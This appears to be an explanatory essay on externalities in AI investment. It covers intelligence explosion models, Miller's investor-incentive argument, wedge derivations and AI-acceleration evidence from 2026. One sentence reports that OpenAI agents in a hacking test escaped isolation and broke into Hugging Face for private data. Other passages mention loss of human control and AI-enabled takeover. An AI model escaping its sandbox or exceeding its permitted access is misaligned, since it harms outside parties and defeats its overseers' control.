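# Externalities of investing in firms that could cause a good or a catastrophic intelligence explosion

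## What an externality is, and how an AI investment could have a very large one

An externality is an effect of a transaction on people outside it that the price does not reflect. Economists have used the idea for about a century to explain how voluntary trade can still produce too much of some things and too little of others. Investment in artificial intelligence may raise the same problem on an unusual scale. When someone buys shares in an AI laboratory, only the buyer and the seller agree to the trade, but the money could help build a system that cures or kills people who have never heard of the company.

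### Private value and social value

A steelworks sells steel at $100 a ton (the numbers here are invented). Each extra ton it makes in a day costs slightly more than the one before, so that ton number q costs 40 + q/10 dollars. The owner stops at 600 tons, when making another ton would cost more than it sells for. But the smoke from each ton also does $20 of damage to the lungs and laundry of people downwind, who don't buy the steel and whom the owner doesn't compensate. Including that damage, ton number q costs 60 + q/10 dollars, which reaches $100 at 400 tons. The last 200 tons therefore bring the owner $2,000 in profit while doing $4,000 of damage to the neighbours.

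The private marginal value of a good is what one more unit is worth to the person who decides whether to add it. The social marginal value is what that unit is worth to everyone, including that person. For the 500th ton of steel, the private value is a gain of $10 after costs, and the social value is a loss of $10.

Research that rivals can copy is the opposite case. Suppose a seed company could spend another $1 million on breeding a hardier wheat. It would earn $800,000 before its rivals copied the method, and the rivals and their customers would gain $1.5 million. The company would lose $200,000, so it doesn't do the research, even though people as a whole would gain $1.3 million.

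For investment, the useful quantity is the wedge, the difference between the social and the private value of one more dollar invested. In the wheat example, each dollar returns 80 cents to the company and $2.30 to everyone together, so the wedge is $1.50. Ignoring interest, investors keep investing until the last dollar returns exactly a dollar to them. The social optimum, the allocation of investment that is best when everyone's gains and losses are counted, is reached when the last dollar returns exactly a dollar to everyone together. If returns fall as investment grows, investors stop too early when the wedge is positive and too late when it is negative.

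The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou concluded in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that private investors produce too much of what does unpriced harm and too little of what does unpriced good. His examples included factory smoke and industrial improvements that an inventor can neither patent nor keep secret. The optimal output in the steel example is 400 tons, which still produces smoke, and Pigou did not conclude that all smoke should stop. An optimal amount of AI research could likewise carry some risk.

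Some external benefits reach everybody at once. A public good is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that a seller cannot keep from people who refuse to pay. Street lighting and national defence are the usual examples. Paul Samuelson showed in 1954 that the right amount of a public good is the amount at which one more unit's total benefit to everyone equals its cost. A private buyer weighs only his own benefit against that cost.

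Protection from a disaster that would affect everyone is a nearly pure public good, because nobody can sell a lower risk of human extinction to one household and withhold it from its neighbors. If $1 billion of research reduced that risk by an amount worth one dollar to each of eight billion people, it would be worth $8 billion in total, but no individual would have reason to pay more than a dollar for it.

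### The intelligence explosion

The reason to think an AI firm could affect all of humanity goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes Good's paragraph in full. An intelligence explosion, as Good named it, is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems.

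Whether an intelligence explosion follows, as I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would, depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and how soon. Yudkowsky illustrates the point with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi's reactor ran at a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, which was slow enough to control, because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. With the same k and no late neutrons, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky means this as an illustration, not as evidence about AI, but it explains why researchers care so much about delay. A company can use better software almost immediately, whereas better chips may have to wait years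 for a factory.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) therefore concentrate on software in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The September paper's 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They consider an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

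Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, which economists call r. Improvements to AI enlarge the automated workforce, but they also use up the easy discoveries. If r is below 1, the second effect is larger and progress peters out. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if r is above 1, it accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from historical data on three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

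Those conditions are very uncertain. Some tasks may be hard to automate, suitable data may run short, and a single training run can take three months or more. The most serious doubt seems to be whether there would be enough computing power. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow that way.

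### Who would feel the effects

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in under ten years. The paper illustrates this pace by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into one decade, so that about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test. The gains might include much longer healthy lives and material abundance.

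Customers would pay for some of this, and prices would reflect that part. But if a patient buys a new drug that stops them carrying a disease, a neighbour who would have caught it from them also benefits, without being party to the sale.

The harms would spread at least as widely. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Never having used an AI product would not protect someone from an engineered epidemic. Nor would it protect them if a government or company used a sudden lead in AI to escape every check on its power, or if humans lost control of AI systems altogether, which, according to the paper, could in the extreme case lead to human extinction.

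AI development has already harmed an outsider on a small scale. In 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation got onto the internet and broke into another company, Hugging Face, to obtain private information.

An investment can have a large external effect even if it changes the probability of a catastrophe only very slightly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that another $1 billion for a careless laboratory raised the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, and each life valued at $1 million (American regulators use a much higher figure), the expected loss is $8 billion, or eight times the investment. The tiny part of that loss that would fall on the investors themselves is not external. Spending that lowered the risk by one in a million would have an external benefit of about the same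 size. Whether the effect is good or bad depends on what the laboratory builds, since, as Yudkowsky remarks, an intelligence explosion is not necessarily either, and which it is would depend on the AI's goals.

### How near an explosion seemed in November 2026

By then, AI systems did much of the work of building AI systems. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the code that Anthropic accepted rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) puts it above 90% in November, and reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. These are the companies' own measures of how much work AI does, which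 may not reflect how much it speeds up research.

Anthropic has set a threshold for the speed of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automated research is a plausible cause. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Luisa Rodriguez, reports that in August the company did not believe its models had reached this point (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building its own successors). In September, Chan and colleagues wrote about a different and less exact threshold, the one for an intelligence explosion. They judged that productivity gains had not reached it but were probably getting close.

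Newer evidence has superseded the August finding. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and published its results on 5 November. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In Rodriguez's account, METR's overall estimate was a doubling, with a range from 1.3 to 3, and METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Five days later, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold. In the filing, which Zinner (2026) quotes in the newsletter piece *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic said it based the decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.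 In its description of its newest released model, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic said that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty.

The acceleration is probably real, but outsiders can't verify much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The measured gains also concern well-specified tasks. Users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, and if they were even roughly right, most of that gain did not carry over to the company's overall progress.

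An explosion also requires more than a doubling of pace, because each speed-up must lead to another. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus among experts on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off. It warns that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

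### Miller's question and four answers

Anthropic made its declaration in a prospectus, a document for people deciding whether to buy a company's shares. In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business that Might Bring About a Technological Singularity*, the economist James D. Miller (2012) had asked what such people would do if the firm might make them trillions or might set off an intelligence explosion that destroyed the value of money. He concluded that their incentives would probably push the firm away from the social optimum. He has in mind a much faster explosion than anything METR measured. In MIRI's *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies* (2013), he sees a significant chance of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, becoming orders of magnitude smarter within days.

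There are four views on whether investors put the right amount of money into AI. Miller's view is that they put too little into research that could end very well for humanity and too much into research that could end in disaster. A second view is that competition draws too much money into every kind of AI research, including the promising kind, as firms race for the same prize. A third is that AI attracts too little investment because its developers keep only a small part of the value they create. The fourth view, the most favourable to markets, is that owners with a great deal to lose, and the prices at which they trade, already limit dangerous investment.

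## The case that markets underfund the good path and overfund the bad one

Miller argues that even if investors acted as though they affected the outcome, they would fund too little research on the good path and too much on the bad one, because they would ignore what was at stake for everybody else. He says that basic economic theory "could easily show" this, but he doesn't give the derivation. The argument is a fallback, since most of his chapter is about investors who ignore catastrophe because each is too small to affect whether it happens. Some investors might not think that way. Someone who expects a utopia to bring billions of years of bliss might pay a great deal to make it very slightly more likely, as in Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward justifies a bet at any odds.

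### Deriving the claim

A utopian path is a research programme whose intelligence explosion, if one occurs, would be very good for humanity. On a dystopian path it would be disastrous. Real programmes might be able to end either way, but the pure cases are easier to analyse. Suppose investors put x dollars into one path, and define:

- R(x): the money the investment earns.
- p(x): the probability of the explosion, which rises with x.
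- v: what the explosion would be worth to the average person, in dollars. It is positive on a utopian path and negative on a dystopian one.
- m: the number of people whose stakes the investor counts. A selfish investor has an m of 1, and one who cares equally about a spouse and two children has an m of 4.
- c: the cost of capital, meaning what each dollar would have returned elsewhere.

To the investor, the investment is worth R(x) + p(x)·v·m − c·x. That total is largest when one more dollar would add exactly what it costs:

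r(x) + p′(x)·v·m = c

Here r(x) is the extra money that the last dollar earns, and p′(x) is the extra probability that it buys. The social optimum satisfies the same condition with N, the whole population, in place of m:

r(x) + p′(x)·v·N = c

The wedge is the difference between the two left-hand sides:

p′(x)·v·(N − m)

Since p′(x) is positive and N is larger than m, the wedge has the same sign as v. The investor therefore invests too little in a utopian path and too much in a dystopian one.

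The derivation assumes diminishing returns, so that for any given m the left-hand side falls as x grows. Otherwise the x that solves the equation could be the worst amount to invest instead of the best. The direction of the error survives without this assumption, though. Suppose the investor picks whichever x is best for m people, and a planner picks whichever is best for N people. Neither would gain by switching to the other's choice. Adding those two inequalities together cancels all the financial terms and leaves

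(N − m)·v·[p(planner's x) − p(investor's x)] ≥ 0

So the planner never accepts a lower chance of utopia than the investor does, or a higher chance of disaster.

Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that r(x) is the same for society as for the investor, which leaves out the gain to customers who would have paid more than the price and the loss to rivals whose business is taken. The second is that money put into one path has no effect on the other.

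*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the conventional externality, which harms only third parties, with a shared catastrophe such as human extinction, which also harms every firm in the race. In the formula, even a selfish investor has an m of 1 in a shared catastrophe, while a steelworks owner unaffected by the plant's smoke has an m of 0. With an N of eight billion, this difference barely changes the wedge.

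Economists have recently applied the same reasoning to AI problems that don't threaten anyone's survival. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a model of the cyber risks of deploying AI, a firm counts its own expected losses and a planner counts those losses multiplied by 1 + e, where e is the harm to outsiders for each dollar of harm to the firm. For Miller's selfish investor, 1 + e is eight billion. The planner never deploys more AI than the firm would, and sometimes deploys none when the firm would deploy some. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) gives an example of underfunding, in which someone who produces a valid test of AI capabilities captures only a fraction of its value to society and so invests too little in keeping it valid. Both results follow from the assumption that outsiders bear some of the cost or enjoy some of the benefit, and neither is an estimate of how much.

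At the investor's chosen x, the last dollar just breaks even, so investing slightly more or less costs the investor almost nothing. But the effect on everyone else is the full wedge. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) relies on this property in a model where firms install AI agents that may divert some of the proceeds. If all the firms cut their capacity slightly at the same time, the private gains and losses cancel out and the external effects remain. Under the model's conditions, a small enough cut makes people better off.

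### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that investing $1 billion changes the odds of an outcome by one in a million, as in the careless laboratory example. Here the outcome is an intelligence explosion in which each of the world's eight billion people has $10 million at stake. A selfish investor's expected stake is then a millionth of $10 million, or $10, while the world's is $80 billion. Suppose also that the dystopian project would make a profit of $100 million and the utopian project would lose $100 million.

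| Project | Profit or loss | Value to a selfish investor | Value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dystopian | +$100 million | +$99,999,990 | −$79.9 billion |
| Utopian | −$100 million | −$99,999,990 | +$79.9 billion |

The investor funds the dystopian project and turns down the utopian one. For each dollar invested, the wedge is almost $80 on the utopian path and almost minus $80 on the dystopian path, compared with $1.50 in the wheat example.

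This investor knows exactly how much their money changes the odds and values their own life at the full $10 million. They would decide differently only if they counted the stakes of more than about 10 million people, because 10 million times $10 is $100 million. For a family of six, the total is only $60. A pension fund with 10 million members would be roughly indifferent if its managers gave the members' lives the same weight as their savings, but managers don't usually do that.

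Giving the investor a larger personal stake doesn't help much. A billionaire who valued their own survival at $1 billion would still add only $1,000 to the calculation. An investor who put an infinite value on utopia would fund the utopian project, but Miller doubts that many investors value it that highly. He suggests that someone with a typical discount rate might see little difference between fifty years of bliss and an eternity of it. At 5% a year, fifty years of bliss is worth about 91% as much as an eternity.

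The conclusion about social value also holds for much smaller probabilities. The dystopian project's profit would outweigh its expected harm only if the $1 billion raised the chance of disaster by less than one in 800 million. Nobody can measure a change in probability that small, or even one in a million, so the $80 figure can't be used to estimate the actual wedge. The example supports Miller's claim about the direction of the error better than it supports any claim about its size.

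In principle, the people outside the deal could pay the investor to choose differently. A payment of 1.25 cents from each of them would cover the loss on the utopian project or match the profit on the dystopian one, and each would get an expected $10 in return. Miller's later essay *adam smith meets ai doomers* helps to explain why this doesn't happen. Miller, who taught free-market economics, still thinks markets cope well enough with a noisy bakery, which can settle with a handful of neighbours, perhaps by giving them free bread. If the bakery pollutes the air of a whole city, there are too many people to bargain with, but a city government can step in. Global pollution requires governments to agree with one another, and they are less likely to act if the benefits come now and the harm comes later. With AI, people don't even agree that there will be any harm.

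*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that firms do not account for the costs of catastrophic risk when they decide how far to scale up their models or when to release them. It compares these risks with environmental ones, but only in narrow respects, such as the possibility of irreversible harm.

### When one path takes money from the other

So far, the money for each path has come from outside AI. In practice, the paths may compete for the same investors and researchers. Suppose that each dollar put into path 1 draws k dollars away from path 2. The external value of that dollar is then

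(N − m)·(p₁′·v₁ − k·p₂′·v₂)

The sign of v₁ is no longer enough to tell whether investors put too little into path 1, because that also depends on the effect the money would have had in path 2.

If path 1 is utopian and path 2 is dystopian, diverting money from path 2 strengthens the case for path 1. In the example, if half of the utopian project's $1 billion came from an equally potent dystopian project, its external benefit would rise from $80 billion to $120 billion. If that half came instead from another utopian project three times as effective per dollar, the world would give up $120 billion in expected benefits to gain $80 billion. Investors can therefore overfund a project that is good for humanity if it takes money from a better one, and underfund a harmful project if it keeps money away from a much worse one.

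Some growth models have this feature. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a model by the economist Charles Jones in which inventors work on either conventional technology or safety technology. In the more sophisticated version, conventional growth is only less good than safety, not bad in itself, and the two compete for innovation resources.

Funding for one path could also attract money to the other, which would make k negative. For instance, a careful laboratory might show that a technique works, and investors might then back careless imitators. If each dollar for the utopian path brought more than a dollar into an equally potent dystopian one, funding the utopian path would do more harm than good.

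In the extreme case, k is 1 and the total amount of money is fixed, so investors can only get the split wrong, overfunding one path by as much as they underfund the other. Miller's claim about how much money each path gets then weakens to a claim about their shares.

### Do markets choose the right direction for technology?

*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu 2023) models a problem of this kind in an economy with a fixed number of scientists. They can work on either of two competing technologies, and they choose whichever earns them more. One technology harms outsiders, and a planner who could reassign the scientists but not change prices would take that harm into account.

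The planner would want a lower ratio of harmful to harmless technology than the market produces. If sellers' markups are the same for both technologies, the planner's ratio divided by the market's ratio is

(1 − τ)^(σ/(1 − δσ))

Here τ is roughly the external harm per dollar that the harmful technology adds to output. σ measures how easily one technology can substitute for the other, and δ measures how much past discoveries in a field make new ones there easier. When σ and δ are both large, so is the exponent, and even a modest external harm can misdirect a lot of research.

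For energy, Acemoglu estimates σ and δ from the car-industry patents of 3,412 firms in 58 countries, which gives an exponent between 5 and 6 with five-year intervals. He takes the harm from a published estimate that each ton of carbon dioxide does $185 of damage worldwide. About 14% of that damage falls on the United States. If the planner counts only the American share, τ is 0.13, and the ratio of fossil-fuel to clean technology should be 44% of what the market produces (57% with ten-year intervals). If the planner counts worldwide damage, τ is 0.94, and the planner would shut down fossil-fuel technology almost entirely.

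Counting worldwide damage instead of American damage replaces m with N. A planner who considers only Americans makes a smaller version of the error Miller's investor makes, counting a seventh of the harm rather than one part in eight billion.

Acemoglu also reviews evidence that research follows profit. If it didn't, the wedge would matter much less. When carbon taxes raised fuel prices, car firms patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Amy Finkelstein found that American policies that enlarged the market for certain vaccines made clinical trials of them about 2.5 times as likely. In Acemoglu's model, if past discoveries help later work in the same field enough, researchers eventually abandon one technology entirely, and the starting point determines which one survives. His estimates for energy, health care and automation are all below that threshold. If AI were above it,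 an early error in funding could be very hard to reverse.

This supports the direction of Miller's claim well, at least where the external harm is known. Acemoglu wants readers to treat his figures with "ample caution", and accepts that too little innovation overall could be a bigger problem than its direction, or that governments could choose worse than markets. His paper discusses AI only because he thinks it may replace too many workers. He finds a much smaller distortion for automation than for energy. The planner's ratio of automation to other technology is 18% below the market's, and correcting the difference would be worth about 1% of consumption.

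Applying the model to an intelligence explosion is harder. Acemoglu concentrates on external effects that economists can measure, so that a government can correct them without guessing which technology will succeed. There are published, though disputed, estimates of the cost of a ton of carbon dioxide, but no comparable estimate of how much investing another $1 billion in an AI laboratory would change the chance of disaster. People also disagree about which laboratories are on the utopian path.

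### Unverified agents

In a reply published with Miller's chapter, the economist Robin Hanson accepted Miller's reasoning but called his assumptions "quite extreme" and said he would rather have seen market failures under less extreme ones. But the gap between private and social returns exists wherever an investment puts people at risk who have no say in it, even without an intelligence explosion or money losing its value.

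Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a more ordinary case, in which firms use AI agents' work without checking it. Agents can do more work at a falling cost, but checking it takes the time of human experts, which remains scarce. A firm skips the check whenever checking costs more than the firm itself expects to lose from a failure, even if other people would lose far more. It keeps the money it saves, while most of the risk falls on the rest of the economy.

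In the model, the harm is the work that agents do, multiplied by the share that humans don't verify and by how far the agents have drifted from what people wanted. To take another invented example, if agents did 100 units of work, humans verified 60% of it, and the drift was 10%, the harm would be 4 units. This harm reduces what people can consume or invest. It would be zero if the agents hadn't drifted at all or if humans verified all of their work.

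Catalini and colleagues call this the "Trojan Horse" externality. An AI agent's bad work looks like good work until something goes wrong, unlike a steel mill's smoke, which is easy to tell apart from its steel. Their examples include software that passes every test but contains a hidden vulnerability, and a hedge fund that earns steady returns by accumulating a risk that nobody notices until the fund collapses. Buyers have no reason to pay less until someone finds the defect. Having another AI check the work is cheap, but that AI is likely to miss the same errors if it learned from similar data, and the firm may end up more confident than it should be.

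The paper is almost entirely theoretical and does not estimate how much unverified work firms already rely on or how much damage that work does. It is also mainly about firms that use AI, whereas Miller's claim is about the investors who decide which AI research goes ahead. Still, it seems easier to believe that firms skip expensive checks than that one of them will remake the world in a few days. Both arguments depend on the same gap between m and N.

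Catalini and colleagues want policymakers to treat the infrastructure for checking AI as a public good, which would place it among the investments that Miller claims markets underfund. But they also advise investors to invest in it. They expect that as agents make ordinary work cheap, profits will shift to firms that can verify the results and accept liability for them. If they are right, r(x) for this kind of safety work could be high enough to attract a lot of private money. Miller's claim would still hold if investors put in less than the social optimum, but the shortfall could be much smaller than in the worked example, where the utopian project loses money and gets no funding.

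## Why small investors may disregard the catastrophe

The investor in the worked example funded the dystopian project because one person's share of the harm was small compared with the profit. Miller's main argument also applies to less selfish investors. He thinks most shareholders in a large company will disregard a catastrophe simply because they can't change what the company does. He also argues that some kinds of catastrophe would make the shares a better buy.

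### Buying a share without changing the outcome

Miller's chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, treats investors as small if their purchases have no lasting effect on the share price. If a company's prospects make its stock worth $20, a purchase may briefly push the price slightly above $20, but it falls back when somebody else sells. By this standard almost everyone is small. Even Bill Gates would be a small investor in IBM if he owned $100 million of its stock.

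Such an investor has no effect on the company's research either. In the wedge formula, p′(x) is zero for this person's dollars, so someone who cared equally about all eight billion people would make the same decision as someone who cared only about themselves. Miller still assumes self-interest, to exclude people who consider what would happen if everyone invested as they did.

In his model, an attempt to build an AGI has three possible outcomes. The firm may fail, in which case its investors lose money. It may succeed in building an enormously profitable AGI, which might develop drugs or outperform hedge funds, and money keeps its value. Or the attempt may cause a "foom", an intelligence explosion that destroys the value of money. Money could become worthless because everyone is dead, because nothing is scarce any more, because whoever is in charge ignores old property rights, or because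 people are so rich that their past savings are trivial.

Investing pays off only if the firm achieves riches. Small, self-interested investors would therefore not invest in a firm that could only fail or cause an intelligence explosion. Even if the explosion would be wonderful, they would enjoy it just as much without investing.

Miller then compares two research programmes, Path 1 and Path 2. Each has a 98% chance of failing, a 1% chance of making its investors rich and a 1% chance of causing an intelligence explosion. An explosion on Path 1 would be utopian, while one on Path 2 would kill everyone. If the financial returns are the same, small investors are equally willing to fund either path, and if Path 2 is slightly cheaper, they prefer it.

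In his 2013 interview with MIRI, Miller compared the AI company to a mine that probably contains mithril, a precious metal from Tolkien's novels. Digging might also wake a Balrog, a monster that would destroy civilisation. The man raising money for the mine tells a nervous backer that no single backer's money is essential, because he can probably get the funds elsewhere, perhaps from people who don't believe in Balrogs. He adds that even if this expedition never starts, someone else will eventually dig there because mithril has military uses, so the backer faces the risk either way and might as well own some of the mithril. The relevant question for the backer is how much their own investment raises the chance of destruction, and Miller thinks that for most investors the increase is zero or very close to it.

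Whether a small investment has exactly zero effect on the chance of disaster matters a lot to an altruistic investor. At the odds in the worked example, investing $1,000 would raise that chance by one in a trillion. The expected cost would be a thousandth of a cent to a selfish investor and $80,000 to everyone together. If other people would replace 99% of any money an investor withheld, the expected cost to everyone would still be $800, which could easily exceed the profit on the investment. So the argument for disregarding the catastrophe applies to altruists only if others would replace almost all the money, and economists disagree about how much, if at all, withdrawing money affects a firm.

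As evidence that people ignore very small effects, Miller cites those who took the singularity most seriously. Many of them thought that donating to the Singularity Institute, the charity that later became MIRI, made a good outcome more likely, but they kept spending money on holidays, candy and video games. Miller admits he did too. This is fairly weak evidence about investors, since turning down one company's shares is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up holidays.

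### Why a disaster can be a tie

So far, the catastrophe has made no difference to the investor's choice, but it can also tip the choice towards the firm. An investor choosing between the firm's stock and a government bond does better with the stock if the firm gets rich and better with the bond if the firm fails. After a catastrophic explosion, both are worthless. Miller calls these outcomes a win, a loss and a tie.

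Suppose that the stock is worth nothing if the firm is unsuccessful, and that the investor cares only about the average return. The stock is then worth buying if

A · p(riches) / [p(riches) + p(unsuccessful)] > B

Here A is what a dollar of stock pays if the firm achieves riches, and B is what a dollar in the bond pays if money still has value. The formula omits the probability of the explosion because the investor's choice makes no difference if it happens. Rearranging the formula shows that the stock has to pay [p(riches) + p(unsuccessful)] / p(riches) times as much as the bond.

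| Programme | Unsuccessful | Riches | Explosion | Multiple required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths 1 and 2 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 99 |
| More explosion, less failure | 49% | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| More explosion, less riches | 98% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 197 |
| Path 7 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2 |
| Path 8 | 1% | 1% | 98% | 2 |

On Paths 1 and 2, the stock has to pay 99 times as much as the bond. The second row is not one of Miller's own examples. In it, the firm is no more likely to make anyone rich and 50 times as likely to cause an intelligence explosion, yet it needs to offer investors only about half as much. Miller's Paths 5 and 6 also illustrate that failure can deter investors more than a dystopian explosion does.

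A firm on Path 8 might write thousands of self-improving programs, hoping that one makes money, much as drug companies test large numbers of compounds. Such a firm would almost certainly cause an intelligence explosion. But if it paid the same dividends as a firm on Path 7, which can't cause one, an investor choosing between stock and the bond should find the two firms' stocks equally appealing.

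In the interview, Miller gives the extreme case of a huge asteroid that might hit the Earth and kill everyone. You should be willing to bet everything you own that it will miss, because you will either win or be dead. Stock in a company certain to end in either riches or an explosion would be a similar bet. The multiple required would be 1, so the stock would be worth buying if it paid slightly more than the bond, even if the chance of riches were one in a million.

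The third row of the table shows how much this depends on which outcome the explosion replaces. Miller holds the chance of riches constant and assumes that the extra danger reduces only the chance of ordinary failure. If a more reckless programme also makes a profitable, controllable AGI less likely, investors have a financial reason to avoid it. If half of a firm's chance of riches were replaced by extra danger, the firm would have to offer 197 times the bond's payoff.

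Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, give a more general version of the tie, which also applies to investors who dislike risk. For two assets that pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices is

V₁ / V₂ = E[M·Y₁ | M > 0] / E[M·Y₂ | M > 0]

Y₁ and Y₂ are the payoffs, E[ ] is an average over possible futures, and M is how much investors value another dollar in a given future. M is zero if they are dead or already have everything they could want. The formula averages only over the futures where M is positive, so the chance of an explosion cancels out. As Hanson noted in his reply to Miller, share prices therefore estimate a firm's returns assuming that money still has value, but people also care about the cases where it doesn't.

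But the investor can also spend the money. On Path 8, the bond and the stock are both worthless 98% of the time. An asset would have to promise about 50 times as much as on Path 7, where money always keeps its value, to persuade someone who believed those odds to save a dollar. The stock would compare just as well with the bond, but people would save much less. Miller's result is therefore about how investors divide the money they have decided to save. A firm that frightened them badly enough could still find it hard to raise any money.

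### A promise not to build utopia

On Paths 3 and 4, the firm can control what its AGI becomes. It has a 98% chance of being unsuccessful and a 2% chance of building an AGI. If it builds one, it can let the AGI undergo an intelligence explosion or keep it limited and collect the riches. An explosion would be utopian on Path 3 and would kill everyone on Path 4.

Investors will buy the stock only if they expect the firm to choose riches. On Path 4 they can be confident that it will, because its managers don't want to die. The stock has to pay 50 times as much as the bond on that path. On Path 3, everyone, including the investors, would rather have the utopia. Investors know that the firm would choose it and their shares would become worthless, so no payoff is large enough to attract them. Each would be glad if the firm succeeded but would rather someone else funded it.

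Miller concludes that a firm might deliberately make its research incompatible with safe design. He imagines that programmers have a framework for building friendly AGI that makes any explosion very likely to go well. A firm that used the framework would be on something like Path 3. To reassure its backers, the firm would instead choose a design that made the framework difficult to use. If it then caused an explosion by accident, a terrible result would be more likely.

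Miller allows that the firm might adopt the framework if doing so made ordinary failure less likely and didn't guarantee that an explosion it chose to cause would be utopian. This exception seems important, because an AGI that does what its makers want would presumably be easier to sell. The argument assumes that managers are free to give up their investors' profits for the sake of utopia, and that a utopia would leave the investors with nothing.

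### Would money lose its value?

Some of these results would reverse if money kept its value after a good explosion. If property rights survived in Path 1's utopia, and the firm's shareholders did as well there as they would with riches, Path 1 would have a 2% chance of paying off, and its stock would have to pay 50 times as much as the bond. Path 2's stock would still have to pay 99 times as much, because its explosion kills everyone. Selfish investors would then prefer Path 1, and a firm on Path 3 would have nothing to promise them.

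The same investors would be just as happy with an explosion that left shareholders rich and everyone else powerless, even though that would be a disaster for humanity. So if money kept its value, investors would care whether they survived with their property, but they could still ignore what happened to other people. A small investor would also be just as replaceable.

Wealth could plausibly matter more after AGI than it does now. Today, a rich company can't simply buy brilliant research, because good researchers are scarce and hard to recognise, and many of them care about more than pay. If an AI could do the work, anyone who could afford the computers could run as many copies as they liked. Most people would no longer be able to bargain with their labour, so those who started without wealth or influence would have fewer ways to gain them. Even an extremely productive economy would have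 limited land and computing power, and as long as many owners traded with one another, they would need prices.

New York University economist Maresca (2025) models households that accept lower returns on productive capital because owning wealth would give them a strategic advantage once transformative AI arrived. This is almost the opposite of Miller's premise. In the model, expecting such an AI raises interest rates long before anyone builds it.

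The two positions are compatible to some extent. Miller's riches outcome is defined as one where money keeps its value, even though an AGI may completely remake society. A world where AI does most of the work and capital owners hold most of the power could count as riches, though a grim form of it. Miller's argument requires only some chance of a more extreme outcome in which old claims to wealth lose their value, and human extinction would certainly qualify. The disagreement is over how likely the other such outcomes are, especially the one Paths 3 and 4 depend on, a utopia that cancels everyone's shares.

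In the terms of its capped-profit company, which limited how much investors could earn, OpenAI advised them to think of their money as a donation, because it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. They invested billions of dollars anyway. In 2025, OpenAI restructured that company as a public benefit corporation, whose investors hold ordinary stock. The warning shows that a leading developer thought the possibility worth mentioning. It is poor evidence that investors believed it, since both people who expected money to become worthless and people who ignored the warning would have been willing to sign.

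### Evidence from asset prices

If savers expect money to lose its value, interest rates ought to be higher. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that this is true whether they expect AI to be good or bad. People who think they will soon be much richer want to borrow and spend now, and people who think they will soon be dead don't want to lend. A standard approximation for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, is

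r ≈ ρ + γg + d

Here ρ is impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and d is the annual chance that money stops mattering. γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If γ is 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 11% a year adds 18 percentage points to the interest rate. A 1% annual chance of extinction adds only about one point.

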